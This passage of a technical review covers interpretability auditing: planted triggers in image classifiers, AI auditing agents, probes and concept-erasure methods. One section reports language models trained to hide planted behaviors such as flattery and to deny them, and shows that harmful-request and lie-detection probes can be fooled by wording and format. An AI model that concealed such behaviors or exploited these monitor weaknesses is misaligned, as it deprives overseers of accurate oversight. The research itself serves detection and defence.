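Saliency maps did poorly even on images that contained a patch. Casper and colleagues measured how well the maps from 16 tools matched the patch's position. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the change in the output, beat it consistently.

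The main trial used nine methods that generate or search for images likely to cause the wrong label, including several forms of feature visualization. An auditor can use these methods without an image that contains the trigger. For each trigger, 100 people saw a method's ten best images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Ten separate groups, 1,000 people in all, each saw images from one of the nine methods or from a set that combined them.

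No single method reached 50%, and none recovered the style triggers. The combined set did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. Pictures of the output for the target class were more useful than pictures of individual internal neurons, which often showed features unrelated to the trigger.

The best single method scored 49%, as Casper, Yun and colleagues report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024). That figure includes lucky guesses. If k is the share of answers in which people recognized the trigger, and the others were random guesses, then

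k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

so k is about 0.42. In addition, the participants knew that a trigger existed and had it in front of them among the options. Recognizing "fork" in a list is much easier than looking at pictures for "cicada" and thinking of forks unprompted. The result is therefore probably optimistic about what uninformed auditors would find with these pictures.

### A fork that means "cicada"

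The fork is closer to natural context than a pasted smiley because it is an ordinary object already in the photographs. Casper and colleagues used an object detector to find training images with forks and relabeled some of them "cicada". They relabeled about one in 1,500 of all training images. ImageNet has roughly 1.28 million training images, or about 1,280 per class, so this would be about 850 images. Around two in five images labeled "cicada" would have shown a fork and no insect.

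The fork replaced the cicada, whereas a player's hands appear alongside a violin. The trial therefore covers only the error where context alone triggers the label. It doesn't test whether an auditor would notice that a model misses violins when no hands are present.

The fork is also easier to recognize as a mistake, because nobody expects cutlery in a picture of an insect. Casper and colleagues point out that any ImageNet network will associate forks with food. That is a more realistic example of a network absorbing context, but few people would be surprised to see a fork in a generated picture of a meal. The trial did not score whether people noticed this association.

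The 2024 competition adds some evidence on unprompted discovery. The network also contained four secret triggers of the same kind as the fork: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. They worked only 17.6% to 40.0% of the time. Contestants had to name them without a list of options. The five entries got 15 of 20 guesses right, and two of them found all four triggers.

Both perfect entries, however, compared the faulty network with a clean one. For a natural confound there may be no clean network, since another network trained on the same violin photographs would probably learn to associate hands with violins too. One of them, and a third entry that found three triggers, also steered their generated images away from the usual appearance of the target class. This helps to isolate a planted trigger, but it could suppress context that normally appears with the class.

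One contestant guessed "boxing gloves" for "punching bag", which was marked wrong because the secret trigger was a potted plant. Gloves often appear beside punching bags, so the tool may have found a real confound that was missing from the answer key.

### AI agents as auditors

Trials with people are expensive, and participants who have learned the answer cannot take part again, so recent work has turned to AI agents. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 130 image models with planted dependencies. One model gave birds a lower score when they were not on a beach. The fork trial could not cover this kind of error, in which a lack of context lowers the score.

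The agent suggests a possible dependency, generates or edits images to test it, and reads the model's scores. It then checks its conclusion on ten new images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the two sets' scores are not clearly different, it starts another round. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better than those of earlier automated methods, but it described weaker dependencies less accurately. It also had difficulty finding more than one dependency. Li and colleagues built ten models with two dependencies each. The agent found both in four of the five models that required both attributes for a high score, but in only one of the five where either attribute was enough, probably because it stopped after finding the first. A violin model that responds to hands or to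 a music stand could therefore pass a second audit after its developer fixed only one problem.

This agent was comparable to an informed participant in the 200-person study. Its instructions were to "reveal biases in the classifier's behavior", and they listed settings and environments as one type of bias, with surfboards on a beach as an example. All 130 models had a planted dependency, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a dependency in a model that had none. For models without planted dependencies, it reported that the image model CLIP relies on classrooms to recognize teachers and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Generated images supported both reports, but without a list of these models' actual dependencies, it is unclear what the agent missed.

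Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial on language models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess. Most of these behaviors are not context-confounded concepts, but one comes closer. If the user seemed to be a researcher at Anthropic, the model gave only positive feedback. The auditing agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

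With ordinary conversation alone, the Haiku 4.5 agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault, averaging 51.3% across the tools for one training recipe and 22.2% for another. On the harder set, nine of the twelve tools did worse than conversation alone. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so stronger agents would probably do better, but the large difference between recipes means that the success rate in one trial is weak evidence of how often other faults would be found.

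Some agents also failed to recognize evidence they already had. One target grew more enthusiastic as conversations went on, and a tool's summaries described this directly, but the agents took it for flattery. Human teams have sometimes done well at comparable tasks. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which three of four teams uncovered a language model's hidden objective.

False alarms may be a more serious problem. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor examined a language model with no planted quirk and was allowed to report that it had none. The auditor correctly did so in 49% and 53% of cases under two sets of instructions to the model, but in only 8% when the instructions forbade the model to deny having a goal. Its false reports typically described a vague goal of keeping users engaged. Even at a false-alarm rate of 50%,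 an auditor that caught every quirk would make two false reports for every true one if one model in five had a quirk.

### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

Casper and colleagues suspect that planted triggers are easier to find because training tends to link trigger and label very strongly. The faulty models in the 200-person study were also extreme, with spurious scores above 0.85. But strength isn't the only difference. The fork trigger worked less than a third of the time, but might still have stood out because it was so out of place.

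An auditor who relies on common sense will find an out-of-place context harder to detect. Many people could guess before testing that a violin model might depend on hands, but no one would guess that a cicada model depends on forks. Li and colleagues found some evidence of this. Their agent described familiar dependencies more accurately than unusual ones, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly to aprons worn by men. An auditor who starts with plausible guesses may therefore do better on natural confounds than on planted ones.

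The evidence points the other way for tools that read a model's activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three such tools on behaviors that had arisen in ordinary training. The tools had previously helped auditors find behaviors planted in language models. In one example, the familiar names "max" and "min" misled the model Gemma-3-27B about a line of code that adds a number called "min" to a random one. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after an edit changed the names to "a" and "b".

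An AI agent, run on models from three companies, read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behavior. None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions, whichever company's model it ran on. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a planted behavior often shows up in the activations as something foreign to the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. A natural cause is usually an ordinary part of the input, so finding it in the activations is not surprising. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behavior but almost never the link between them. One of the tools describes activations in plain language, and its descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

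This is a reason to doubt that success on planted faults carries over to natural ones, at least for tools that rely on something looking out of place. The agent judged edits that someone had already proposed, so the result doesn't directly measure discovery. The comparison also didn't include tools that change the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues originally found the natural causes by having an agent edit prompts and measure the results, which cost $1 to $2 per investigation. But the agent investigated only behavior it had flagged as unexpected, so this approach, like SpuriVerse, can miss a context that usually leads to the right answer.

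## Can probes tell a used concept from a correlated one?

An auditor who already suspects a context can look for it in the network's activations. The usual tools are the linear probe and TCAV. In the trial by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected a hospital tag when the auditor tested for that tag specifically. Both tools depend on labeled examples, and correlations in those examples can make a network seem to use a context that it ignores.

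### From example pictures to a sensitivity score

To train a linear probe for hands, an auditor collects some pictures with hands and some without, runs them through the network and records the activations of one layer, written z. Logistic regression or a similar procedure then finds a weight for each activation, and a constant b, such that

z · v + b > 0 for pictures with hands

z · v + b < 0 for pictures without hands

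where v is the list of weights. The probe's accuracy on new pictures measures how well a simple classifier can read the concept from that layer. The list v, usually scaled to length 1, is the concept vector. An even simpler way to get one is to take the average activations for pictures with hands and subtract the average for pictures without them.

Because a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the concept, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) also brings in the rest of the network, in a calculation that Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, set out. Let h(z) be the class score as a function of the layer's activations. For each picture x of the class, the auditor computes how fast the score would change if the activations moved along the concept vector:

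S(x) = ∇h(z) · v

TCAV score = share of the class's pictures with S(x) > 0

The auditor then compares this score with the scores of vectors trained on random pictures. An irrelevant concept should score about 0.5. The TCAV score measures how often the vector raises the class score, not by how much, so a concept that raises every violin score slightly gets a 1, as does one that doubles every violin score.

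The answer can also depend on the layer. In a network trained on ImageNet, probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. TCAV scores in a late layer indicated that stripes increase the network's outputs for "tiger" and "leopard", but scores in earlier layers indicated no effect. Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend testing several layers.

### How correlated examples tilt the vector

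Suppose a layer has only two activations. The first is 1 when a picture shows a violin and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for hands. Half of the auditor's pictures show violins. Hands appear in 95% of the pictures with violins and 5% of those without. Subtracting the average activations for pictures without violins from the averages for pictures with them gives a violin vector of (1, 0.95 − 0.05), or (1, 0.9). The same calculation for hands gives (0.9, 1). The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.994, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles.

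Suppose a model's violin score depends only on the violin activation, as it should. Moving along the hands vector raises that activation by 0.9, so the violin score rises for every picture and hands get a TCAV score of 1, falsely suggesting that the model relies on hands. In a faulty model that responds only to hands, the "violin" vector also gets a 1, which would wrongly reassure the auditor. If hands appeared in half of the violin pictures and half of the others, the vectors would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both errors would disappear.

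A classifier probe could avoid the problem in this example, because the violin activation separates the two groups perfectly. Real activations are noisier, which puts the probe in the same position as the model in the first section's least-squares calculation, where the hands gained weight as the view of the violin got worse.

Nicolson and colleagues give a formal definition of this fault. The vector v₁ for one concept is entangled with a second concept if

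a⁺ · v₁ > a⁻ · v₁

for the activations a⁺ of every picture that contains the second concept and the activations a⁻ of every picture that doesn't. The word "every" makes this very strict. The violin vector above gives 1 to a violin without hands and 0.9 to hands without a violin, so it would not count as entangled, although it is almost identical to the hands vector. In their experiments, they measured cosine similarity instead.

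Nicolson and colleagues tested how correlated concepts affect TCAV, using synthetic images of colored and patterned shapes. One class, "striped triangles", depended only on pattern and shape. When all combinations were equally common, only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, red also scored highly. The network recognized all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so the researchers think it unlikely that the network used color. This shows that the network did not need red, but red might still have raised its score for the class, because every red shape was a triangle. Testing the network on red striped squares would be more conclusive.

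### Forcing the vectors apart

The nearly identical "beard" and "necktie" vectors from CelebA come from Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*. Their remedy is to train all the concept vectors together and penalize any that are not at right angles:

total loss = ordinary loss + α × ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

Each row of C is one concept vector. If the vectors have length 1, CCᵀ contains their cosine similarities, and it equals the identity matrix I when the vectors are all orthogonal. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal, and steering the image generator along the new necktie vector added a necktie without also adding facial hair.

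Putting the vectors at right angles doesn't guarantee that their directions are correct, though. In the violin example, turning the two vectors apart by equal amounts until they are at right angles gives exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1). But suppose the hands activation takes the values 0 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. The original vectors are then (1, 1.8) and (0.9, 2), and the same procedure gives about (0.95, 0.32) for violins and (−0.32, 0.95) for hands. The violin vector still has a hands component, and moving along the hands vector now lowers the violin activation, so TCAV would show hands counting against "violin" in a model that ignores hands.

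The remedy can also push the directions for related concepts too far apart. Beards and mustaches are both facial hair, so a network may well represent them in similar directions. If the true directions were 60° apart, spreading them evenly to 90° would make each wrong by 15°.

Erogullari and colleagues checked for damage by measuring how well each vector still separated portraits with and without its concept. The average AUC fell only slightly during fine-tuning. It rose for some concepts, such as "pale skin", and fell most for "young". When α was too large, the average dropped sharply. But this check uses the same correlated portraits. A lower AUC for "young" might mean that the vector has lost either part of the concept or a correlated cue that it should never have contained.

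### Accurate probes for the wrong thing

High accuracy on similar data is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found the right concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with 148 kinds of object and a standard ImageNet network. For each object, such as a horse, they did the following:

1. They trained a probe on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
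2. They ran it on further pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as "horse".
3. They trained another probe to separate these false positives from ordinary pictures without horses.
4. They tested both probes on new pictures, 100 with horses and 100 without.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy. The probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, even though their training pictures did not contain the object. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

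These figures probably exaggerate the role of context. A cow mistaken for a horse has similar legs and a similar coat, which are features of the animal, not its surroundings. The other probe's training pictures were also selected using the ordinary probe, so the two vectors were bound to be somewhat similar, whereas no such selection links sinks to toilets. The experiment does show that an auditor can get respectable accuracy from a probe trained without any examples of the concept.

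Other evidence from the same study suggests more directly that probes rely on context. The pictures closest to the "car" vector showed whole street scenes with roads and buildings. The "building" probes often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps to detect sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues reduced such errors by training probes to match the object's outline, so that a road contributed nothing to "car". But this requires someone to outline the object in every training picture.

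A context can also be easier to probe than the concept that matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained probes on a skin-cancer network. Probes for medical signs reached only 60% to 75% accuracy, even with better-chosen negative examples, while probes for possible confounds such as rulers and dark corners reached 80% to 90%. An auditor who ranked concepts by probe accuracy would put the confounds first whether or not the network used them.

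### ICON: dividing up a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition*, by Rane and colleagues, analyzes concepts jointly rather than one at a time. It estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other listed concepts and the outcome (the label the model should predict).

The auditor needs a table with one row per picture and one column per labeled concept, plus a column for the outcome. The method then works as follows:

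1. Rescale every column and every activation to have mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted mix of activations and the weighted mix of concepts that vary together most. If H holds the activations and C the concepts and outcome, this means choosing weights u and w, each of length 1, to maximize the covariance of Hu and Cw. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
3. Subtract what these mixes explain and look for the next pair, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
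4. For each mix of activations, rank the concepts by the size of their weights in the matching mix. Predict the activations from the top concept, then add the others one at a time. Each concept gets credit only for the extra variance it explains.
5. Add up each concept's credit, counting each mix by its contribution to the layer's variance, and divide by the total variance.

The results are shares of the layer's variance:

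sum of all concept shares + outcome share + unexplained share = 1

A probe's score for hands doesn't show whether the auditor left stage lighting off the list of concepts. ICON's unexplained share gives some warning of this, because it includes any variation that the listed columns don't account for. But it doesn't identify what is missing, and it also includes any listed concept that the network represents nonlinearly.

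The ranking in step 4 suppresses false alarms, but it has a drawback. The table below shows the method applied to a model whose final score is a weighted sum of a violin cue and a hands cue, each either +1 or −1. The third column is the share of the score's variance that the hands cue explains on its own.

| Weights (violin, hands) | Hands agree with violin | Hands considered alone | ICON, violin | ICON, hands |
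|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 95% | 81% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 50% | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 95% | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 95% | 97% | 3% | 97% |

In the first row, ICON correctly clears a model that ignores hands. But in the third row, hands have two thirds of the violin's weight and get only 3%, because almost all the variance is shared and the rule assigns it to the stronger cue. A modest change in the weights reverses the result. Rane and colleagues state that this rule is a convention, since the data cannot determine how to divide shared variance. An auditor can reduce the problem by collecting examples in which hands and violins are less correlated, as in the second row.

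ICON can also attribute the effect of an unlisted context to the outcome. If a model relied entirely on stage lighting that matched the presence or absence of violins in 95% of pictures, and lighting was not on the list, ICON would attribute 81% of the score's variance to violins and leave 19% unexplained.

### Tests with known answers

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images whose causes they controlled. They defined 100 concepts, of which only 15 affected the images. Another 60 were each correlated with one of those 15, at strengths of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They trained 90 networks and calculated the true importance of each concept in the last three layers. Their error measure was half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares of importance, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong.

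In the two hidden layers, ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. In the final score, one of those methods was slightly better, at 0.14 against ICON's 0.15. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance assigned to irrelevant concepts grew 8 to 12 times with linear probes and at most 1.2 times with ICON. ICON's error leveled off at about 250 labeled images, while its closest competitor needed about 5,000 to do as well in the last hidden layer.

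An error of 0.34 still means that ICON misassigned about a third of the total importance. The probes' error is larger partly because their scores are not shares of variance and so are on a different scale. The simulation also left out the hardest case, a network that uses two strongly correlated image features, because the attributes that shaped the images were independent of each other.

Rane and colleagues next used real photographs of skin lesions. They added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each version. They audited all ten networks on the same images, in which lens and melanoma were weakly correlated (0.30). The lens's share of the final score rose from about 0% for the network trained with no added lenses to 43% for the one trained with the most. To compare methods, they rescaled these figures to exclude the unexplained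 share, which was about 80% or more in the hidden layers.

They then audited the clean network, which had been trained on images without the lens, on sets of images in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON attributed less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers to the lens every time. The linear probe attributed up to 12% to it, although the network never changed. The probe could predict the lens from the network's response to melanoma, so its score rose with the correlation in the auditing data. TCAV scores stayed high and fluctuated.

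A similar test used a timestamp that often appeared alongside the lens. The audited network relied on the lens, but its training data never included the timestamp. ICON again stayed below 1%, while one version of TCAV ranged from 0.5% to 11% across auditing sets.

These results are good evidence that ICON avoids false alarms, but they are less informative about whether it misses real confounds. Both highly correlated tests took zero as the correct answer, which favors a rule that gives weaker correlated concepts almost nothing. The networks that did use the lens were audited only at the low correlation of 0.30. It would be useful to audit them at 0.94 as well, to see whether the lens still gets a substantial share.

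ICON also did well on brain scans, where nobody knew in advance which concepts the network used. A network trained to identify binge drinkers was right 60.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's final score mainly to sex, while a probe also identified several health-related concepts. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, which supports ICON's result.

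For a network that predicted age, ICON attributed 77% of the prediction's variance to real age and could not attribute about 22% to any listed concept. The 77% is weak evidence of how the network worked, because any equally accurate prediction would share about that much variance with real age. It is more informative that none of the 30 other concepts added more than about 0.4%. Probes had ranked employment status and sex highly, but both correlate with age or with things that do. A separate statistical test that controlled for age and the other leading concepts found no sign that the predictions depended on either.

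### Probes for harmful requests and lies

Developers of language models also train probes to detect dangerous requests or dishonest answers, but the probes can pick up on wording instead. In *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), probes separated harmful from harmless requests with over 98% accuracy on data like their training data. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, usually scoring above 95%. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the collection, much as the pneumonia network could recognize the hospital.

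To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of each harmful request while keeping its form, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread" in a request for instructions. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Some of the substitutions were unnatural, which may have contributed to the errors, but the probes also flagged 40% to 80% of ordinary harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

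The fault was in the probes, not the language models. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models' answers were correct at least 96.5% of the time. An auditor who relied on the probes alone could have concluded that the models confused harm with phrasing.

The format of a prompt can also confound a probe. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes for whether a model recognizes a test may respond to the format of benchmark questions, though its experiments cover only one small model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that concept vectors trained on different framings of the same concept were far less alike than vectors trained on separate halves of the examples from a single framing. An auditor can therefore run a simple check by training the probe on two differently worded sets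 of examples and comparing the results.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested lie-detection probes from earlier work on Llama 3.3 70B. The model answered questions truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely as characters such as a flat-earther. Most of the probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. However, a probe could do this from the instructions alone, because only the false answers followed a prompt to play a character. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, the AUC of one probe, which reads the model's response to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

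In another test, the prompt asked for a sum in square brackets. The correct answers broke that instruction, as in "(13)", and the wrong answers followed it, as in "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answers as more truthful most of the time, with AUCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The remaining probe did well on this test but ranked the answers in another completely backwards. The probes had apparently learned to detect compliance, which usually accompanies honesty in their training examples.

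To separate obedience from truth, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe with added examples in which the prompt demanded a false answer. The probe reached an AUC of 0.976 on the answers with shared character prompts and 1 on all three of their tests for confounds. They had designed its training data to break the correlations those tests cover, so the perfect scores don't show how it would handle others. Results on another model, Gemma 4, suggest that others exist, because the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.171 on the answers with shared character prompts.

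## What does changing the activations add?

A probe can read hands from a network's activations even if the network makes no use of them. Causal probing tests for use by changing the concept's trace in the activations and measuring how the output changes. To find out whether a violin model relies on hands, an auditor would do the following:

1. Train a probe for hands on one layer, which gives a concept vector v.
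2. Run a photograph through the network up to that layer and change the activations along v, either erasing the trace of hands or flipping it from "present" to "absent".
3. Run the remaining layers on the changed activations and record the violin score.
4. Repeat with a change of equal size in a random direction and compare the two effects.

The last step is necessary because almost any disturbance can lower a score.

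### Erasing a concept

Let h be the layer's activations and let v have length 1. Erasure by projection removes the part of h that lies along v:

new h = h − (h · v)v

For example, if h = (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h · v = 2.6 and the new activations are (1.44, −1.08). Their dot product with v is zero, so this probe can no longer detect hands. A newly trained probe might still find them along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a new probe after each projection and removes its direction, until probes do no better than always guessing the more common answer. If the removed directions are at right angles to each other and form the columns of V, the final activations are (I − VVᵀ)h.

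Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to find out which grammatical information the language model BERT needs to predict words. Before any edit, BERT predicted the correct word about 94% of the time. The table gives percentages except in the second column.

| Erased property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
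|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but erasing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, probe accuracy and importance had a rank correlation of only 0.09.

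The result for grammatical role is weaker than it looks. INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, both edits left it with the same accuracy, 4.67%. In another control, they gave the model the erased property back as an extra input and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered to only 73.8% for grammatical role, compared with over 92% for every other property, so erasing grammatical role had probably removed other information as well.

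Later methods remove much less. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a concept is hidden from every linear classifier exactly when all its classes have the same average activations. Removing a single direction is therefore enough to hide a yes-or-no concept such as hands from these classifiers. Mean projection removes the direction from one class average to the other. LEACE removes the same direction but projects at an angle chosen to change the activations as little as possible. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes using either method instead of INLP because both should remove the target information more precisely.

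Hiding a concept from linear classifiers doesn't necessarily hide it from the rest of the network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) points out that probes on later layers can sometimes recover a property that INLP removed from an earlier one. An unchanged output after erasure is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

### Flipping it instead

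Flipping replaces one value of a concept with another. If m is the average of h · v over photographs without hands, the simplest version is

new h = h − (h · v − m)v

AlterRep is a related method that moves the activations to the other side of the boundary drawn by INLP's probes. A third approach trains a probe, which need not be linear, and changes the activations by gradient steps until the probe gives the desired answer:

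new h = h − step size × ∇(probe's error for the answer "no hands")

A limit on the total change keeps the new activations close to the original ones. FGSM makes the change in one large step, and PGD makes it in many small steps.

An auditor can also copy part of the activations from another input, a method called activation patching. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), erasure tests whether the model needs the information, while patching tests whether the information is enough to produce the behavior.

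### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

An edit meant for hands can leave some of the hands behind or damage the violin. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both faults with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edit. Completeness is how closely the target concept's probabilities match the intended ones after the edit. Selectivity is how little the probabilities for other concepts change. Both use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

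completeness of a flip = 1 − distance from the intended probabilities

selectivity = 1 − (distance between the probabilities before and after) / (largest possible distance)

When the edit is an erasure, the intended probabilities for a yes-or-no concept are 50:50, and the distance counts double so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S:

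reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

Suppose an auditor flips hands to "absent", and the hands probe then gives "absent" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The edit also lowers the violin probe's probability for "violin" from 0.9 to 0.45. The distance is 0.45 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 0.5. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 / 1.4, or about 0.64, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. The harmonic mean is low when either score is low, so an edit that changed nothing would score close to zero despite its perfect selectivity.

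Canby and colleagues compared six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door". The goal was to change how BERT represents the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), which determines the verb's form, without changing how it represents the number of the noun nearest the verb ("keys"). The table shows each method's best result in the last layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
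|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient flip | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient flip | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient flip | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient methods did best in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and AlterRep did best in the last three. More reliable edits tended to change BERT's answers more. BERT's verb choices were right 98.6% of the time before editing, but almost always wrong after most AlterRep edits.

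AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the gap between their results must come from AlterRep flipping the concept and INLP erasing it. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure scores badly because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the validation probes were never trained on anything like the erased activations. Some of the low completeness may therefore reflect the probes' errors on unfamiliar activations rather than information that erasure left behind. For hands, flipping to "absent" should therefore work better than erasing, because photographs without hands exist but no photograph is halfway between having hands and not having them.

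A newer method does without the guiding probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that a probe may draw its boundary in a different place from the model. Their method, HDMI, follows the model's own output scores. To turn a singular subject into a plural one, it repeats

new h = h + step size × ∇(score of "are" − score of "is")

On the same kind of sentences, with the language model Llama-3-8B, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. Most of its lead over AlterRep came from selectivity (0.81 against 0.65). On another grammar test, however, FGSM was more reliable than HDMI (0.96 against 0.63). On several tests all the methods had a perfect selectivity of 1, perhaps because the property they had to preserve, the type of the last preposition, hardly varied there.

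Despite its high score, HDMI is a poor test of whether a model uses a concept. It changes the activations in whatever way alters the output, so a changed output isn't evidence that the model uses the concept. An auditor would have to run the test in reverse, by raising the violin score and checking whether a validation probe then detects more hands.

### When the "violin" direction contains hands

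When a concept is confounded, the trace that the auditor wants to edit may mix the concept with its context. In the earlier example, a layer had one violin activation and one hands activation, and correlated photographs produced a "violin" vector of (1, 0.9). A photograph of a violin in a player's hands has the activations (1, 1). Erasing the "violin" vector leaves about (−0.05, 0.06), so both activations nearly disappear. The model's score therefore falls to almost zero whether it responds only to violins or only to hands.

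Separate edits can distinguish the two. The table gives the score for the same photograph in four possible models.

| What produces a high score | No edit | Hands erased | Violin erased | Both erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only both together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixed vector gives only the last column, in which all four models look the same. That column is still useful alongside the others, because without it the third model would seem to use neither hands nor violins. In the fourth model, erasing either hands or violins has the same effect, and the auditor can't say which "really" caused the score. Davies and Khakzar call this the Rashomon effect.

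The separate edits are informative only if each one changes its own concept and leaves the other intact, a property called selectivity. After the hands edit, a validation probe should detect the violin as clearly as before, and vice versa. An edit with the mixed vector would fail this check. The validation probes need photographs in which hands and violins are uncorrelated, as Canby and colleagues arranged for their two properties. Otherwise, a correct edit may look unselective.

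Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) show in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* how a mixed edit can produce a false alarm. They trained BERT to detect contradictions using only sentence pairs without "!!" at the end, so it could not learn that "!!" predicts the label. They then estimated the "!!" direction from data in which "!!" was correlated with one label, and erased that direction. With existing methods, including LEACE, accuracy fell, and it fell further as the correlation rose. An auditor would have concluded that the model relied on "!!", but accuracy fell because the edit had also removed some of the information the model needed to recognize contradictions.

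Their own method caused no such loss. Like Erogullari and colleagues' remedy, it trains the concept vectors together and keeps them at right angles. It also attributes a direction to the context only if that direction predicts the context better than guessing and better than it predicts the object. However, when Holstege and colleagues trained BERT on data that did contain the correlation, their method did no better than LEACE, perhaps because training had made the two concepts overlap. No edit along a direction can separate hands from violins if the network has merged them into that direction.

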